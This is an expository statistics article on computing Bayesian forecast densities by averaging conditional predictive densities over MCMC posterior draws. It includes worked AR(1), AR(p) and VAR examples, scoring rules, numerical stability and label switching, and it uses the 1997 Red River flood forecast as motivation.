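# Forecast densities from averaged posterior draws, one and several steps ahead

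## Background: forecast densities, posterior draws and horizons

A forecast density is a probability density for a quantity not yet observed, such as next quarter's inflation or the height of a river next month. The area under it between two values is the probability that the outcome will fall between them. Forecast densities usually come from a statistical model whose parameters are unknown. A Bayesian forecaster therefore averages the densities implied by all possible parameter values, weighting each value by its plausibility given the data. The result is called the posterior predictive density. It rarely has a formula, so forecasters usually approximate it by simulating many plausible parameter values, computing the density that each one implies, and averaging those densities.

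### One number or a density

In early 1997 the US National Weather Service expected a bad spring flood on the Red River. On February 28 it forecast a crest at East Grand Forks, Minnesota, of 47.5 feet if no more rain or snow fell and 49 feet if precipitation was normal. Local officials added three feet to the higher figure and prepared for 52, according to the National Research Council's *Communicating Uncertainties in Weather and Climate Information* (2003). The river crested at 54.35 feet, according to the National Weather Service's *Forecasting Methodology*. Damage in East Grand Forks and in Grand Forks, across the river, came to about $3.6 billion.

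The 49-foot figure was roughly a median. *Service Delivery*, part of the National Weather Service's review of the flood, reports that the river equalled or passed the higher figure in 6 of the 12 outlooks for that site between 1980 and 1997. Many users still took the two figures for a minimum and a maximum. Past forecasts there had missed by about 10 percent, or 5 feet at this height. If the forecast had been, as a crude approximation, a normal density centred on 49 feet with a standard deviation of 5 feet, the probability of a crest above 52 feet would have been 27 percent. Anyone deciding how high to build a dike needs that probability and can't work it out from the 49-foot figure alone.

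The agency had a method for producing such probabilities and ran it that spring on the Des Moines basin, but not on the Red River. It is unclear whether the two cities would have used the result. Some of the people the agency interviewed afterwards wanted a single best estimate, and some said they would look only at the top of any range they were given.

Other forecasters now routinely issue densities. The Bank of England publishes its inflation forecasts as distributions (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery), and the United Nations does the same with its population forecasts (Jordan, Krüger and Lerch, 2017, *Evaluating Probabilistic Forecasts with scoringRules*).

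### The AR(1) model and what "h steps ahead" means

To get a density for a future value, a forecaster needs a model of how the series moves. The simplest useful one is the first-order autoregression, or AR(1):

$$y_{t+1} = \varphi y_t + \varepsilon_{t+1}, \qquad \varepsilon_{t+1} \sim N(0, \sigma^2).$$

Each value is $\varphi$ times the previous one plus a random shock $\varepsilon$, and the shocks are independent. With $\varphi$ between −1 and 1, the series keeps returning towards its mean, which is zero here. (A series with a different mean can be modelled the same way after subtracting that mean.) The idea goes back to Udny Yule, who in 1927 modelled yearly sunspot counts as a combination of the previous two values plus noise. The textbook chapter *Autoregressive Models* describes this history.

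Let $y_T$ be the last observation. A forecast $h$ steps ahead is a forecast of $y_{T+h}$, and $h$ is the horizon. With quarterly data, $h = 4$ means a year from now. For two steps the forecaster applies the equation twice:

$$y_{T+2} = \varphi(\varphi y_T + \varepsilon_{T+1}) + \varepsilon_{T+2} = \varphi^2 y_T + \varphi\varepsilon_{T+1} + \varepsilon_{T+2}.$$

Repeating the substitution $h$ times leaves $\varphi^h y_T$ plus a weighted sum of $h$ shocks. A sum of independent normal shocks is itself normal, so for known $\varphi$ and $\sigma$

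$$y_{T+h} \sim N\!\left(\varphi^h y_T,\; \sigma^2\,\frac{1-\varphi^{2h}}{1-\varphi^2}\right).$$

This is a conditional predictive density, the density of the future value given the data and one fixed set of parameter values. The table shows it for $\varphi = 0.8$, $\sigma = 1$ and a last observation of 2.

| Horizon | Mean | Variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
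| 2 | 1.28 | 1.64 | 1.28 |
| 4 | 0.82 | 2.31 | 1.52 |
| 10 | 0.21 | 2.75 | 1.66 |
| Very long | 0 | 2.78 | 1.67 |

The mean shrinks towards zero and the variance climbs towards $\sigma^2/(1-\varphi^2)$. Ten steps out, the last observation hardly matters any more.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

All the spread in that table comes from future shocks. More past data would not reduce it, because even someone who knew $\varphi$ and $\sigma$ exactly could not predict those shocks.

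Real forecasters also do not know $\varphi$ and $\sigma$. We write $\theta$ for the unknown parameters and $y_{1:T}$ for the data up to time $T$. Uncertainty about $\theta$ shrinks as data accumulate. *Autoregressive Models* gives the standard large-sample result that the usual estimate of $\varphi$ in an AR(1) has a standard error of about $\sqrt{(1-\varphi^2)/T}$. If the true $\varphi$ is 0.8, this is 0.06 after 100 observations and 0.006 after 10,000.

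Both kinds of uncertainty were present on the Red River. April's weather was a future shock. Uncertainty about how high a given flow would reach, at levels above any on record, came mostly from a gap in the hydrologists' knowledge. In the week of the flood, the National Weather Service raised its crest forecast in steps from 50 to 54 feet because it was coming to see that its curve relating flow to height was wrong, not because of its forecast of the flow.

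### Prior, likelihood, posterior

Bayesian statistics expresses uncertainty about $\theta$ as a probability distribution. The prior, $p(\theta)$, describes what the forecaster believes about the parameters before seeing the data. For example, one prior for $\varphi$ makes all values between −1 and 1 equally likely. The likelihood, $p(y_{1:T} \mid \theta)$, is the density that the model with parameters $\theta$ assigns to the observed data. For the AR(1), taking the first observation as given, the likelihood is the product over the later time steps of the normal density $N(\varphi y_{t-1}, \sigma^2)$ evaluated at the observed $y_t$. Parameter values under which the data would have been surprising have a low likelihood.

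Bayes' theorem multiplies the two and rescales:

$$p(\theta \mid y_{1:T}) = \frac{p(y_{1:T} \mid \theta)\, p(\theta)}{p(y_{1:T})}.$$

The left-hand side is the posterior, the distribution of $\theta$ after seeing the data. The denominator does not depend on $\theta$ and only makes the total probability equal one. It is an integral over all parameter values, and for most models nobody can solve it. Martin, Frazier and colleagues (2023) explain in *Bayesian Forecasting in Economics and Finance* that forecasters typically know the posterior only up to that constant.

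Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) is a family of algorithms that simulate from the posterior without the constant. The oldest, which Metropolis and his co-authors published in 1953, works like this for the AR(1):

1. Start at some value of $\theta$, say $\varphi = 0.5$ and $\sigma = 1$.
2. Propose a new value by adding a small random step, as likely in one direction as in the opposite one.
3. Compute likelihood times prior at the proposed value and divide by the same product at the current value. The unknown constant cancels.
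4. If the ratio is 1 or more, move. If it is less, say 0.3, move with probability 0.3 and otherwise stay put.
5. Record where the chain now stands, and go back to step 2.

Hastings generalised the method in 1970. Gibbs sampling, a related method, redraws one block of parameters at a time given the current values of the rest, so for the AR(1) it would alternate between drawing $\varphi$ and drawing $\sigma$. Forecasters could make little use of these methods until fast desktop computers became common towards the end of the century.

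The result is a long list of parameter values, $\theta^{(1)}, \theta^{(2)}, \dots, \theta^{(N)}$, called the posterior draws. As the list grows, the share of draws in any region of parameter values approaches that region's posterior probability. Users commonly discard the first stretch, which still reflects the arbitrary starting point. Neighbouring draws are correlated because each starts from the one before and, in the Metropolis algorithm, may repeat it. This is partly why the lists are long. In a forecast of US economic growth, Jordan and colleagues ran their chain for 20,000 iterations.

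### The posterior predictive density

With the posterior in hand, the rules of probability dictate how to remove $\theta$ from the forecast:

$$p(y_{T+h} \mid y_{1:T}) = \int p(y_{T+h} \mid \theta, y_{1:T})\; p(\theta \mid y_{1:T})\, d\theta.$$

The first factor under the integral is the conditional predictive density, which represents uncertainty about future shocks. The second is the posterior, which represents uncertainty about $\theta$. The integral averages the conditional predictive density over $\theta$, weighted by the posterior.

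For example, suppose $\sigma = 1$, the last observation is 2, and the posterior gives probability 1/4 to $\varphi = 0.7$ and 3/4 to $\varphi = 0.9$. One step ahead, the two conditional predictive densities are $N(1.4, 1)$ and $N(1.8, 1)$, and their heights at 2.4 are 0.242 and 0.333. The posterior predictive density at that point is $0.25 \times 0.242 + 0.75 \times 0.333 \approx 0.310$.

Real posteriors are continuous, so the sum becomes an integral, which rarely has a closed form. One obstacle is the posterior itself, which Martin and colleagues note has a formula mainly when the likelihood belongs to the exponential family and the forecaster picks a prior to match.

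Even with a matching prior, the integral can have a closed form one step ahead but not two. For an AR(1) with such a prior, and the first observation taken as given, the one-step density is a Student t. Two steps ahead, the mean contains $\varphi^2$ and the variance contains $1 + \varphi^2$, and the integral no longer reduces to any standard density. Numerical integration on a grid is feasible for two parameters but not for many. With 100 grid points per parameter, two parameters require 10,000 evaluations and ten require $10^{20}$.

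Applied models can easily have more than ten parameters. In *Forecasting with Bayesian Panel Vector Autoregressions Using the R Package bpvars*, Sanchez-Martinez and Woźniak (2026) describe software for forecasting employment, unemployment and labour force participation in 189 countries for the International Labour Organization. Their model tracks four series per country, and each series depends on the past values of all four. Even with one lag, each country has 16 autoregressive coefficients and 10 variances and covariances. Sanchez-Martinez and Woźniak write the posterior predictive density for horizons 1 to $H$ as an integral of the same kind. It usually has no known analytical form, so they simulate from it.

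### The posterior mode and the plug-in density

A forecaster can also skip the integral and use a single parameter value, commonly the posterior mode, which is the $\theta$ at which the posterior density is highest. An optimisation routine can find the mode without the unknown constant, because dividing a curve by a constant does not move its peak. Under a flat prior, the mode equals the maximum-likelihood estimate.

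Putting such an estimate $\hat\theta$ into the conditional predictive density gives the plug-in density, $p(y_{T+h} \mid \hat\theta, y_{1:T})$. If the posterior mode of an AR(1) were $\varphi = 0.8$ and $\sigma = 1$, the rows of the table above would be the plug-in densities for a last observation of 2. Plug-in densities include the uncertainty from future shocks but not the uncertainty about $\theta$.

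### Three measures of forecast quality

A scoring rule compares a forecast density, which is a curve, with an outcome, which is a number, by assigning a penalty to each pair. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, call a rule proper if a forecaster who believes the outcome follows a certain distribution minimises the expected penalty by reporting that distribution.

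The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the forecast density at the value that occurred:

$$\text{LogS}(f, y) = -\log f(y).$$

The one-step forecast in the table is $N(1.6, 1)$. If the outcome is 2.6, one standard deviation above the mean, the density there is 0.242 and the log score is 1.42 (lower is better). The score depends only on the height of the density at the outcome.

The Kullback-Leibler divergence is the expected loss in log score from forecasting with a density $q$ when outcomes come from a density $p$:

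$$\text{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \int p(y) \log \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\, dy.$$

The divergence between two densities is zero when they are the same and positive otherwise. If outcomes follow $N(1.6, 1)$ but the forecaster uses $N(1.4, 1)$, having taken $\varphi$ to be 0.7 when it is 0.8, the divergence is $0.2^2/2 = 0.02$ and the average log score rises from 1.419 to 1.439. Computing the divergence requires the true density, so it is useful in theory and with simulated data, whereas computing a log score requires only a forecast and an outcome.

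The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, works with the forecast distribution function $F$, where $F(x)$ is the forecast probability of an outcome no greater than $x$. The outcome $y$ becomes a step function that jumps from 0 to 1 at $y$, and the score is the integrated squared gap between the two:

$$\text{CRPS}(F, y) = \int \big(F(x) - \mathbf{1}\{x \ge y\}\big)^2\, dx.$$

For the forecast $N(1.6, 1)$ and the outcome 2.6, the CRPS equals 0.60. Lower is again better. The CRPS is in the same units as the outcome, and it reduces to the absolute error when the forecast puts all its probability on one number. *Easy Uncertainty Quantification (EasyUQ)* (2022) attributes the popularity of the CRPS partly to these two properties. The CRPS also penalizes outcomes far out in the tail less heavily than the log score does. If the outcome had been four standard deviations above the mean, the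 CRPS would have been 3.44 and the log score 8.92.

Jordan and colleagues applied both scores to their growth forecasts from an autoregression whose shocks switch between a calm and a volatile regime. Using data up to the end of 2013, they forecast the four quarters of 2014. The log scores were 4.01, 2.29, 2.52 and 1.96, and the CRPS values were 3.46, 1.36, 1.70 and 0.72. The nearest quarter scored worst on both measures, although its forecast was the most certain. A single score reflects the luck of one outcome as well as the quality of the forecast, so comparisons use averages over many forecasts. But Waghmare and Ziegel point out that two proper rules can rank a pair of imperfect forecasts in opposite orders, even with unlimited data.

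## The averaging estimator, step by step

To plot or score a posterior predictive density, a forecaster needs its height at particular values of $y_{T+h}$. Fix one such value, $y$. The conditional predictive density at $y$ is then an ordinary function of the parameters, $g(\theta) = p(y \mid \theta, y_{1:T})$, and the integral that defines the posterior predictive density is the posterior mean of that function:

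$$p(y \mid y_{1:T}) = \int g(\theta)\, p(\theta \mid y_{1:T})\, d\theta = E[\,g(\theta) \mid y_{1:T}\,].$$

Martin and colleagues point out that many computational methods for forecasting are just different ways of estimating this expectation. The obvious estimate of a mean is a sample mean. With posterior draws $\theta^{(1)}, \dots, \theta^{(N)}$ it is

$$\hat p_N(y) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p(y \mid \theta^{(i)}, y_{1:T}).$$

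This is the averaged density.

As $N$ grows, $\hat p_N(y)$ approaches $p(y \mid y_{1:T})$ by a law of large numbers for Markov chains, which Geyer (1995) gives in *Markov Chain Monte Carlo Lecture Notes*. The ordinary law assumes independent draws, but MCMC draws are correlated. This correlation affects how fast the average converges but not its limit. The main condition for convergence is irreducibility, which roughly means that the chain can reach every region with positive posterior probability from any starting point.

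The averaged density is also a valid density for any $N$, because the mean of non-negative curves with area 1 is itself non-negative with area 1. Gelfand and Smith (1990), in *Sampling-Based Approaches to Calculating Marginal Densities*, use the known result that if the heights of such an estimate converge at almost every point, the total area between the estimated curve and the true one shrinks to zero. The forecast probability of any interval therefore converges too.

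The weights are equal because the draws already reflect the posterior. In the earlier example, the posterior probability was 1/4 on $\varphi = 0.7$ and 3/4 on $\varphi = 0.9$, so 4,000 draws would contain about 1,000 with $\varphi = 0.7$ and 3,000 with $\varphi = 0.9$. The plain average of the forecast densities at 2.4 would again be about 0.310. Also multiplying each term by its posterior density would count the posterior twice.

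### The algorithm

Ravagli and Boshnakov (2020) set out the procedure in *Bayesian analysis of mixture autoregressive models covering the complete parameter space*. In a mixture autoregressive model, each new value comes from one of several autoregressions, and fixed probabilities govern which one. The same steps work for any model whose conditional predictive density has a formula. With the grid made explicit, they are:

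1. Simulate $N$ draws from the posterior and discard the early stretch of the chain.
2. Choose a grid of values of $y$ that covers the plausible outcomes.
3. For each draw, compute the conditional predictive density at every grid point.
4. At each grid point, add the $N$ heights and divide by $N$.

Ten thousand draws and 200 grid points require two million density evaluations, which a laptop does in well under a second when the density is normal. At horizons above 1, step 3 can take more work. A forecaster who only wants the log score can skip the grid and evaluate the averaged density at the outcome.

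Repeated draws must stay in the list because the number of repeats is part of how the chain represents the posterior. To save time, a program can evaluate the density once for each run of identical draws and multiply by the length of the run.

Gelfand, Hills and colleagues (1989), in *Illustration of Bayesian Inference in Normal Data Models Using Gibbs Sampling*, recommend applying the trapezoidal rule to the heights on the grid to check that the area is close to 1. A shortfall usually means the grid is too narrow or too coarse, or the code has a bug.

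The same average works for distribution functions. If $F(x \mid \theta)$ is the probability, given $\theta$, of an outcome no greater than $x$, then

$$\hat F_N(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} F(x \mid \theta^{(i)})$$

estimates the posterior predictive probability of such an outcome. Krüger, Lerch and colleagues (2019) write the estimator in this form in *Predictive Inference Based on Markov Chain Monte Carlo Output*. It gives the probability of passing a threshold, such as the height of a dike, without any numerical integration over the grid.

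### An example with three draws

This example uses an AR(1) with last observation $y_T = 4$, known shock variance 1 and three posterior draws of the coefficient, $\varphi = 0.5$, 0.7 and 0.9. A real forecast would need many more draws, but three are few enough to check by hand. The one-step-ahead predictive densities conditional on these draws are $N(2.0, 1)$, $N(2.8, 1)$ and $N(3.6, 1)$.

| $y$ | $\varphi = 0.5$ | $\varphi = 0.7$ | $\varphi = 0.9$ | Averaged density |
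|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.054 | 0.008 | 0.001 | 0.021 |
| 1 | 0.242 | 0.079 | 0.014 | 0.112 |
| 2 | 0.399 | 0.290 | 0.111 | 0.267 |
| 3 | 0.242 | 0.391 | 0.333 | 0.322 |
| 4 | 0.054 | 0.194 | 0.368 | 0.205 |
| 5 | 0.004 | 0.035 | 0.150 | 0.063 |
| 6 | 0.000 | 0.002 | 0.022 | 0.008 |

At $y = 3$ the averaged density is 0.322, lower than the 0.391 for the middle draw. At $y = 5$ it is 0.063, higher than the middle draw's 0.035. Averaging has moved probability from the centre to the tails. About four fifths of the averaged density at $y = 5$ comes from the draw $\varphi = 0.9$, under which an outcome of 5 would not be unusual.

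The trapezoidal rule on the seven rows gives an area of 0.983. Extending the grid from −1 to 7 raises the area to 0.999, so the first grid was slightly too narrow.

The probability of an outcome above 5 is 0.001, 0.014 and 0.081 under the three draws. The average is 0.032, more than twice the probability at $\varphi = 0.7$.

### Splitting the variance

The law of total variance shows how much of the forecast's spread comes from each kind of uncertainty:

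$$\text{Var}(y_{T+h}) = \underbrace{E[\text{Var}(y_{T+h} \mid \theta)]}_{\text{future shocks}} + \underbrace{\text{Var}(E[y_{T+h} \mid \theta])}_{\text{unknown parameters}}.$$

Every term is conditional on the data. For an averaged density, the first part is the mean of the draws' variances and the second is the variance of their means. In the example each draw has variance 1, so the first part is 1. The means are 2.0, 2.8 and 3.6, which average 2.8, so the second part is

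$$\frac{(-0.8)^2 + 0^2 + 0.8^2}{3} \approx 0.43.$$

The divisor is 3 rather than 2 because this is the exact variance of an equal mixture of three densities. The total variance is 1.43, and about 30 percent of it comes from not knowing $\varphi$. The standard deviation rises from 1 to 1.19.

That is a large share, because the draws are far apart. Their standard deviation is 0.16, which is the standard error of $\varphi$ that the large-sample formula gives for about 19 observations. The share also depends on the last observation. Here it is 4, so the mean one step ahead is $4\varphi$ and the second part equals $4^2$ times the variance of $\varphi$. If the last observation had been 0, all three draws would have implied $N(0, 1)$, and so would their average.

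The average of normal densities generally isn't normal, so these two numbers don't describe the whole curve. In a simulation by Krüger and colleagues, every draw implied a normal density centred on zero, but the variances differed. The exact mixture was a Student t with 14 degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails than a normal density with the same variance.

### Weighted draws and very small numbers

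Some methods do not draw from the posterior directly. Importance sampling draws $\theta^{(i)}$ from another density, $q(\theta)$, that is easy to simulate from, and corrects for the mismatch with weights:

$$\hat p(y) = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, p(y \mid \theta^{(i)}, y_{1:T})}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = \frac{p(y_{1:T} \mid \theta^{(i)})\, p(\theta^{(i)})}{q(\theta^{(i)})}.$$

The unknown constant in the posterior would multiply every weight equally, so it cancels when the weights are divided by their sum. If the three draws in the example had weights 2, 5 and 3, the density at $y = 3$ would be $0.2 \times 0.242 + 0.5 \times 0.391 + 0.3 \times 0.333 \approx 0.344$.

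Gelfand and Smith present this version as an application of Rubin's 1987 idea. They warn that it depends heavily on how close $q$ is to the posterior. If $q$ is a poor match, a few draws get nearly all the weight. In their experiments, the equal-weight average from an iterative sampler did better for the same amount of random number generation.

Both versions can fail on a computer when the densities are too small to represent. Standard double-precision arithmetic rounds any positive number much below $10^{-323}$ to zero. The labour-market model of Sanchez-Martinez and Woźniak covers 756 series (four in each of 189 countries). If each contributed a factor of 0.24 to the joint density, that density would be about $10^{-469}$. The program would store zero for every draw, average the zeros and report an infinite log score.

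The remedy is to work with logarithms. Let $\ell_i$ be the log of the $i$th conditional predictive density and $m$ the largest of the $\ell_i$. Then

$$\log \hat p_N(y) = m + \log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\ell_i - m}\right).$$

Programmers call this the log-sum-exp calculation. It is algebraically the same average, but the largest term in the sum is now $e^0 = 1$, so the sum cannot round to zero. Suppose the three log densities are −1000, −1001 and −1003. Exponentiating them directly gives three zeros. Subtracting the maximum first gives 1, 0.368 and 0.050, whose mean is 0.473, and the result is $-1000 + \log 0.473 = -1000.75$.

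Averaging the logs would give −1001.33, the log of the geometric mean of the densities. The geometric mean does not, in general, produce a curve with area 1. For importance sampling, the program adds $\log w_i$ to each $\ell_i$, uses the same method to compute the logs of the weighted sum and the sum of the weights, and subtracts the second log from the first.

### Where the method and its names come from

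The estimator began as a way to find the posterior density of a parameter, not to forecast. In 1987 Tanner and Wong studied models with missing or hidden data, where the parameter's density would be simple if the hidden values were known. Their algorithm simulated several sets of hidden values, averaged the parameter densities these implied, drew new parameter values from the average, and repeated the cycle.

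Gelfand and Smith simplified the cycle and extended it to the Gibbs sampler. They ran $m$ separate chains, kept the final state of each, and averaged only at the end. In one of their examples, which models event counts with unknown rates, the posterior density of each rate is an average of $m$ gamma densities. This becomes a forecast when the future value replaces the rate and all the unknown parameters replace the quantities that the sampler simulated.

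Many statisticians call the result a Rao-Blackwellised estimator. The Rao-Blackwell theorem, from the 1940s, shows that in estimation from data, replacing an estimator with its conditional expectation given a sufficient statistic (a summary that keeps all the data's information about the parameter) never makes it worse under a convex loss. Simulation has no real counterpart to a sufficient statistic, as Robert and Roberts (2021) remark in *Rao-Blackwellization in the MCMC era*, but it uses the same underlying inequality, that the variance of a conditional expectation is never greater than that of the original quantity.

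The inequality can matter a lot in practice. Suppose the posterior gives probability 1/3 to each of the three values of $\varphi$, and a forecaster wants the probability of an outcome above 5. One method is to simulate a future value from each draw and record 1 if it exceeds 5 and 0 if not. These records have mean 0.032 and variance 0.031. The averaging method records the conditional probability for each draw, which is 0.001, 0.014 or 0.081. These probabilities have the same mean, but their variance is 0.0012. With independent draws, the first method would need about 25 times as many draws to reach the same precision.

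Gelfand and Smith made this argument against smoothing simulated values, which ignores the known form of the conditional density. Gelfand and colleagues had already used the term "Rao-Blackwellized", in quotation marks, in their 1989 report. The word may go back to Berkson in 1955, according to Robert and Roberts.

The name "Rao-Blackwellization" fits MCMC poorly because the draws are correlated. The variance of their average depends on the covariances between terms as well as the variance of each term, so conditioning can reduce the individual variances without reducing the total. In 1994 Liu, Wong and Kong proved that conditioning always helps in a Gibbs sampler that alternates between two blocks of unknowns, if the quantity of interest depends on only one block. They also gave a counterexample in which the quantity depends on both blocks and conditioning makes the estimate worse. Geyer,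 in an article that Robert and Roberts quote, concluded that statisticians should drop the name because it suggests an optimality these estimators lack. He proposed "averaging a conditional expectation" instead. Krüger and colleagues are among the few who have dropped the name, and they call the method the mixture-of-parameters estimator.

*A Short History of Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (2008) goes further and calls Gelfand and Smith's use of the theorem unjustified at the time, because the theorem applied only to independent draws. This seems too harsh, since their $m$ chains ran separately and the $m$ final states were therefore independent. The independence condition was violated when users began averaging along a single chain, where the draws are generally dependent.

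Geyer's objection holds for MCMC in general, but it has little bearing on the usual way of forecasting, which is to run the chain first and then simulate one future value from each draw. Given all the draws, the expected share of simulated values above 5 is exactly the average of the conditional probabilities. The average is therefore a conditional expectation of the share, so its variance can't be larger than the share's, however correlated the draws are. This argument fails if the sampler updates the future value inside the chain as another unknown, because each simulated value then influences the next draw.

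### Calculations that look similar

Averaging the parameters first gives a different forecast. The mean of the three draws is $\varphi = 0.7$, and the density at that value is $N(2.8, 1)$. This has the same mean as the averaged density, but its variance is 1 instead of 1.43.

Averaging quantiles also loses the extra spread. The 95 percent quantiles of the three densities are 3.64, 4.44 and 5.24. Their mean is 4.44, which is again the quantile of $N(2.8, 1)$, but the averaged density puts probability 0.085 above that point rather than 0.05. The 95 percent quantile of the averaged density is 4.76, which a program can compute by averaging the distribution functions and finding where the average reaches 0.95.

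Bayesian model averaging has the same form but works one level up. When the forecaster is unsure which of $K$ models to use, the combined density, as Martin and colleagues give it, is

$$p(y_{T+1} \mid y_{1:T}) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} p(y_{T+1} \mid y_{1:T}, \mathcal{M}_k)\; p(\mathcal{M}_k \mid y_{1:T}).$$

Each density on the right is the posterior predictive density of one model, with that model's parameters integrated out, and the weights are the models' posterior probabilities. Averaging over draws can supply the densities but not the weights. The weights require averaging each model's likelihood for the observed data over its prior, which is a separate and often harder calculation. An average over the draws of a single AR(1) accounts for uncertainty about $\varphi$ but not about whether an AR(1) is the right model.

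The procedure outputs $N$ curves and their mean, which in the example are three normal densities and the averaged density. A common mistake is to treat this output as a sample from the forecast density, as Ravagli and Boshnakov do when they write, after their three steps, that "we obtain a sample from the h-steps ahead density forecast". Such a sample would consist of possible future values of the series, and the table contains none. The three heights at $y = 3$ (0.242, 0.391 and 0.333) are a sample of the height of the conditional predictive density at that point as $\theta$ varies over the posterior.

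To get a sample of future values, the forecaster must also simulate an outcome from each draw's conditional predictive density, which in the example means computing $4\varphi^{(i)}$ and adding a standard normal shock. The simulated outcomes follow the posterior predictive distribution, and the forecaster can count them, sort them or use them in another calculation. Krüger and colleagues treat the parameter draws and the simulated outcomes as two starting points for estimating the forecast distribution. They note that simulating outcomes adds randomness that averaging the densities avoids.

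### Relabelling the components of a mixture

Mixture models raise a difficulty that looks as if it should ruin an average over draws. In a mixture autoregressive model with $g$ normal components, each of order one, the one-step density is

$$p(y \mid \theta, y_{1:T}) = \sum_{k=1}^{g} \pi_k\, N(y;\; c_k + \varphi_k y_T,\; \sigma_k^2),$$

where $\pi_k$ is the probability that component $k$ generates the next value and $c_k$ is its intercept. The numbering of the components is arbitrary. Unless the prior distinguishes them, the posterior has the same height at all $g!$ renumberings of a parameter value, and a chain can jump from one to another in the middle of a run. Statisticians call this label switching. It happened in a series that Ravagli and Boshnakov simulated from three components, where the sampler swapped the second and third.

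Label switching makes many summaries meaningless. Suppose a model has two components with probability 1/2 each and no intercepts, and $y_T = 4$. One component has $\varphi = -0.5$ and $\sigma = 1$, and the other has $\varphi = 1$ and $\sigma = 2$. Suppose also that two posterior draws have these values but with the components numbered in opposite order. Averaging the draws gives $\varphi = 0.25$ and $\sigma = 1.5$ for both components. The density computed from these averages is $N(1, 2.25)$, which has a single peak of height 0.266 at 1. The model that both draws describe has peaks near −2 and 4, and its density at 1 is only 0.035.

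The averaged density does not have this problem. If $\rho$ is any renumbering of the components, then

$$\sum_{k=1}^{g} \pi_{\rho(k)}\, N\big(y;\; c_{\rho(k)} + \varphi_{\rho(k)} y_T,\; \sigma_{\rho(k)}^2\big) = \sum_{k=1}^{g} \pi_k\, N\big(y;\; c_k + \varphi_k y_T,\; \sigma_k^2\big),$$

because the two sides add the same terms in a different order. The two draws in the example give the same curve, so their average is that curve. In general, renumbering the components in any draw leaves that draw's density unchanged, and therefore leaves the mean over all $N$ draws unchanged.

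Ravagli and Boshnakov use a clustering algorithm after the run to restore consistent labels. They need it for their tables of parameter estimates, but a forecaster who wants only the density can skip this step. The forecast also does not depend on whether the chain visits all $g!$ numberings or stays in one.

Zhang (2020) relies on the same invariance in *Forecasting with Bayesian Grouped Random Effects in Panel Data* to forecast investment by firms whose grouping is unknown. The number of groups is also unknown and can change from draw to draw, so "group 2" in one draw may have no counterpart in the next. Each draw still gives every firm a complete forecast density, and those densities can be averaged as before.

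## Computing each draw's density h steps ahead

An averaged density needs the conditional predictive density of every posterior draw. One step ahead, the model usually supplies it directly. At longer horizons the values in between, $y_{T+1}$ to $y_{T+h-1}$, are unknown as well, and the forecaster has to integrate them out. Writing $\omega$ for those values,

$$p(y_{T+h} \mid \theta, y_{1:T}) = \int p(y_{T+h} \mid \omega, \theta, y_{1:T})\; p(\omega \mid \theta, y_{1:T})\, d\omega.$$

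For linear models with normal shocks, this integral has a short formula. For mixture autoregressions, it has an exact formula, but the number of terms grows very rapidly with $h$. For most other models, forecasters have to simulate some or all of the path.

### Linear models with normal shocks

The AR(1) formula for horizon $h$ comes from a two-line recursion. Suppose that, for a fixed draw, $y_{T+j-1}$ is normal with mean $m_{j-1}$ and variance $v_{j-1}$. The next value is $\varphi$ times this one plus an independent normal shock, so it is also normal, with

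$$m_j = \varphi m_{j-1}, \qquad v_j = \varphi^2 v_{j-1} + \sigma^2.$$

Starting from $m_0 = y_T$ and $v_0 = 0$, $h$ steps of the recursion give the mean $\varphi^h y_T$ and variance $\sigma^2(1-\varphi^{2h})/(1-\varphi^2)$. Programming the recursion is safer than programming the variance formula, because some draws may have $\varphi$ very close to 1, where the formula divides one tiny number by another.

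In the earlier example with $\varphi = 0.5$, 0.7 and 0.9, shock variance 1 and last observation 4, the three densities two steps ahead are $N(1.00, 1.25)$, $N(1.96, 1.49)$ and $N(3.24, 1.81)$. Their heights at $y = 3$ are 0.072, 0.227 and 0.292, so the averaged density there is 0.197.

An autoregression of order $p$, or AR(p), uses the last $p$ values:

$$y_t = c + \varphi_1 y_{t-1} + \dots + \varphi_p y_{t-p} + \varepsilon_t.$$

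The mean follows the same equation without the shock, $m_j = c + \varphi_1 m_{j-1} + \dots + \varphi_p m_{j-p}$, with observed values in place of means for dates up to $T$. The variance takes more care. Let $\psi_j$ be the effect of a unit shock on the series $j$ steps later. Then $\psi_0 = 1$ and

$$\psi_j = \sum_{i=1}^{\min(j,p)} \varphi_i\, \psi_{j-i}, \qquad v_h = \sigma^2 \sum_{j=0}^{h-1} \psi_j^2.$$

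The table shows this calculation for $\varphi_1 = 0.5$, $\varphi_2 = 0.3$, $c = 0$ and $\sigma = 1$, when the last two observations are 1 and then 2.

| Horizon $h$ | Mean | $\psi_{h-1}$ | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.300 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 1.250 | 0.500 | 1.250 |
| 3 | 1.015 | 0.550 | 1.553 |
| 4 | 0.883 | 0.425 | 1.733 |

$v_3$ depends on the correlation between $y_{T+1}$ and $y_{T+2}$. Extending the AR(1) recursion to $\varphi_1^2 v_2 + \varphi_2^2 v_1 + \sigma^2$ ignores this correlation and gives 1.40 instead of 1.55.

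A vector autoregression, or VAR, applies the same idea to several series at once. The observation $y_t$ becomes a vector, matrices $A_1, \dots, A_p$ replace the coefficients, and the shocks have a covariance matrix $\Sigma$. Karlsson (2012), in *Forecasting with Bayesian Vector Autoregressions*, carries out the substitution for two lags and two steps. With column vectors and no intercept, the result is

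$$y_{T+2} = (A_1^2 + A_2)\, y_T + A_1 A_2\, y_{T-1} + \varepsilon_{T+2} + A_1 \varepsilon_{T+1}.$$

In general, the weights on the shocks are matrices $\Psi_j$. They follow the same recursion as $\psi_j$, with $A_i$ in place of $\varphi_i$ and the identity matrix as $\Psi_0$. The covariance matrix of the forecast is $\sum_{j=0}^{h-1} \Psi_j \Sigma \Psi_j'$.

Suppose two series have independent shocks, each with variance 1. The first series equals 0.5 times its own last value plus 0.5 times the second's, plus its shock. The second equals 0.2 times the first's last value plus 0.5 times its own, plus its shock. Two steps ahead, the variances are 1.50 and 1.29, and the covariance is 0.35 even though the shocks are independent. A forecaster interested only in the first series needs only its mean and its variance of 1.50, since each element of a normal vector is normal.

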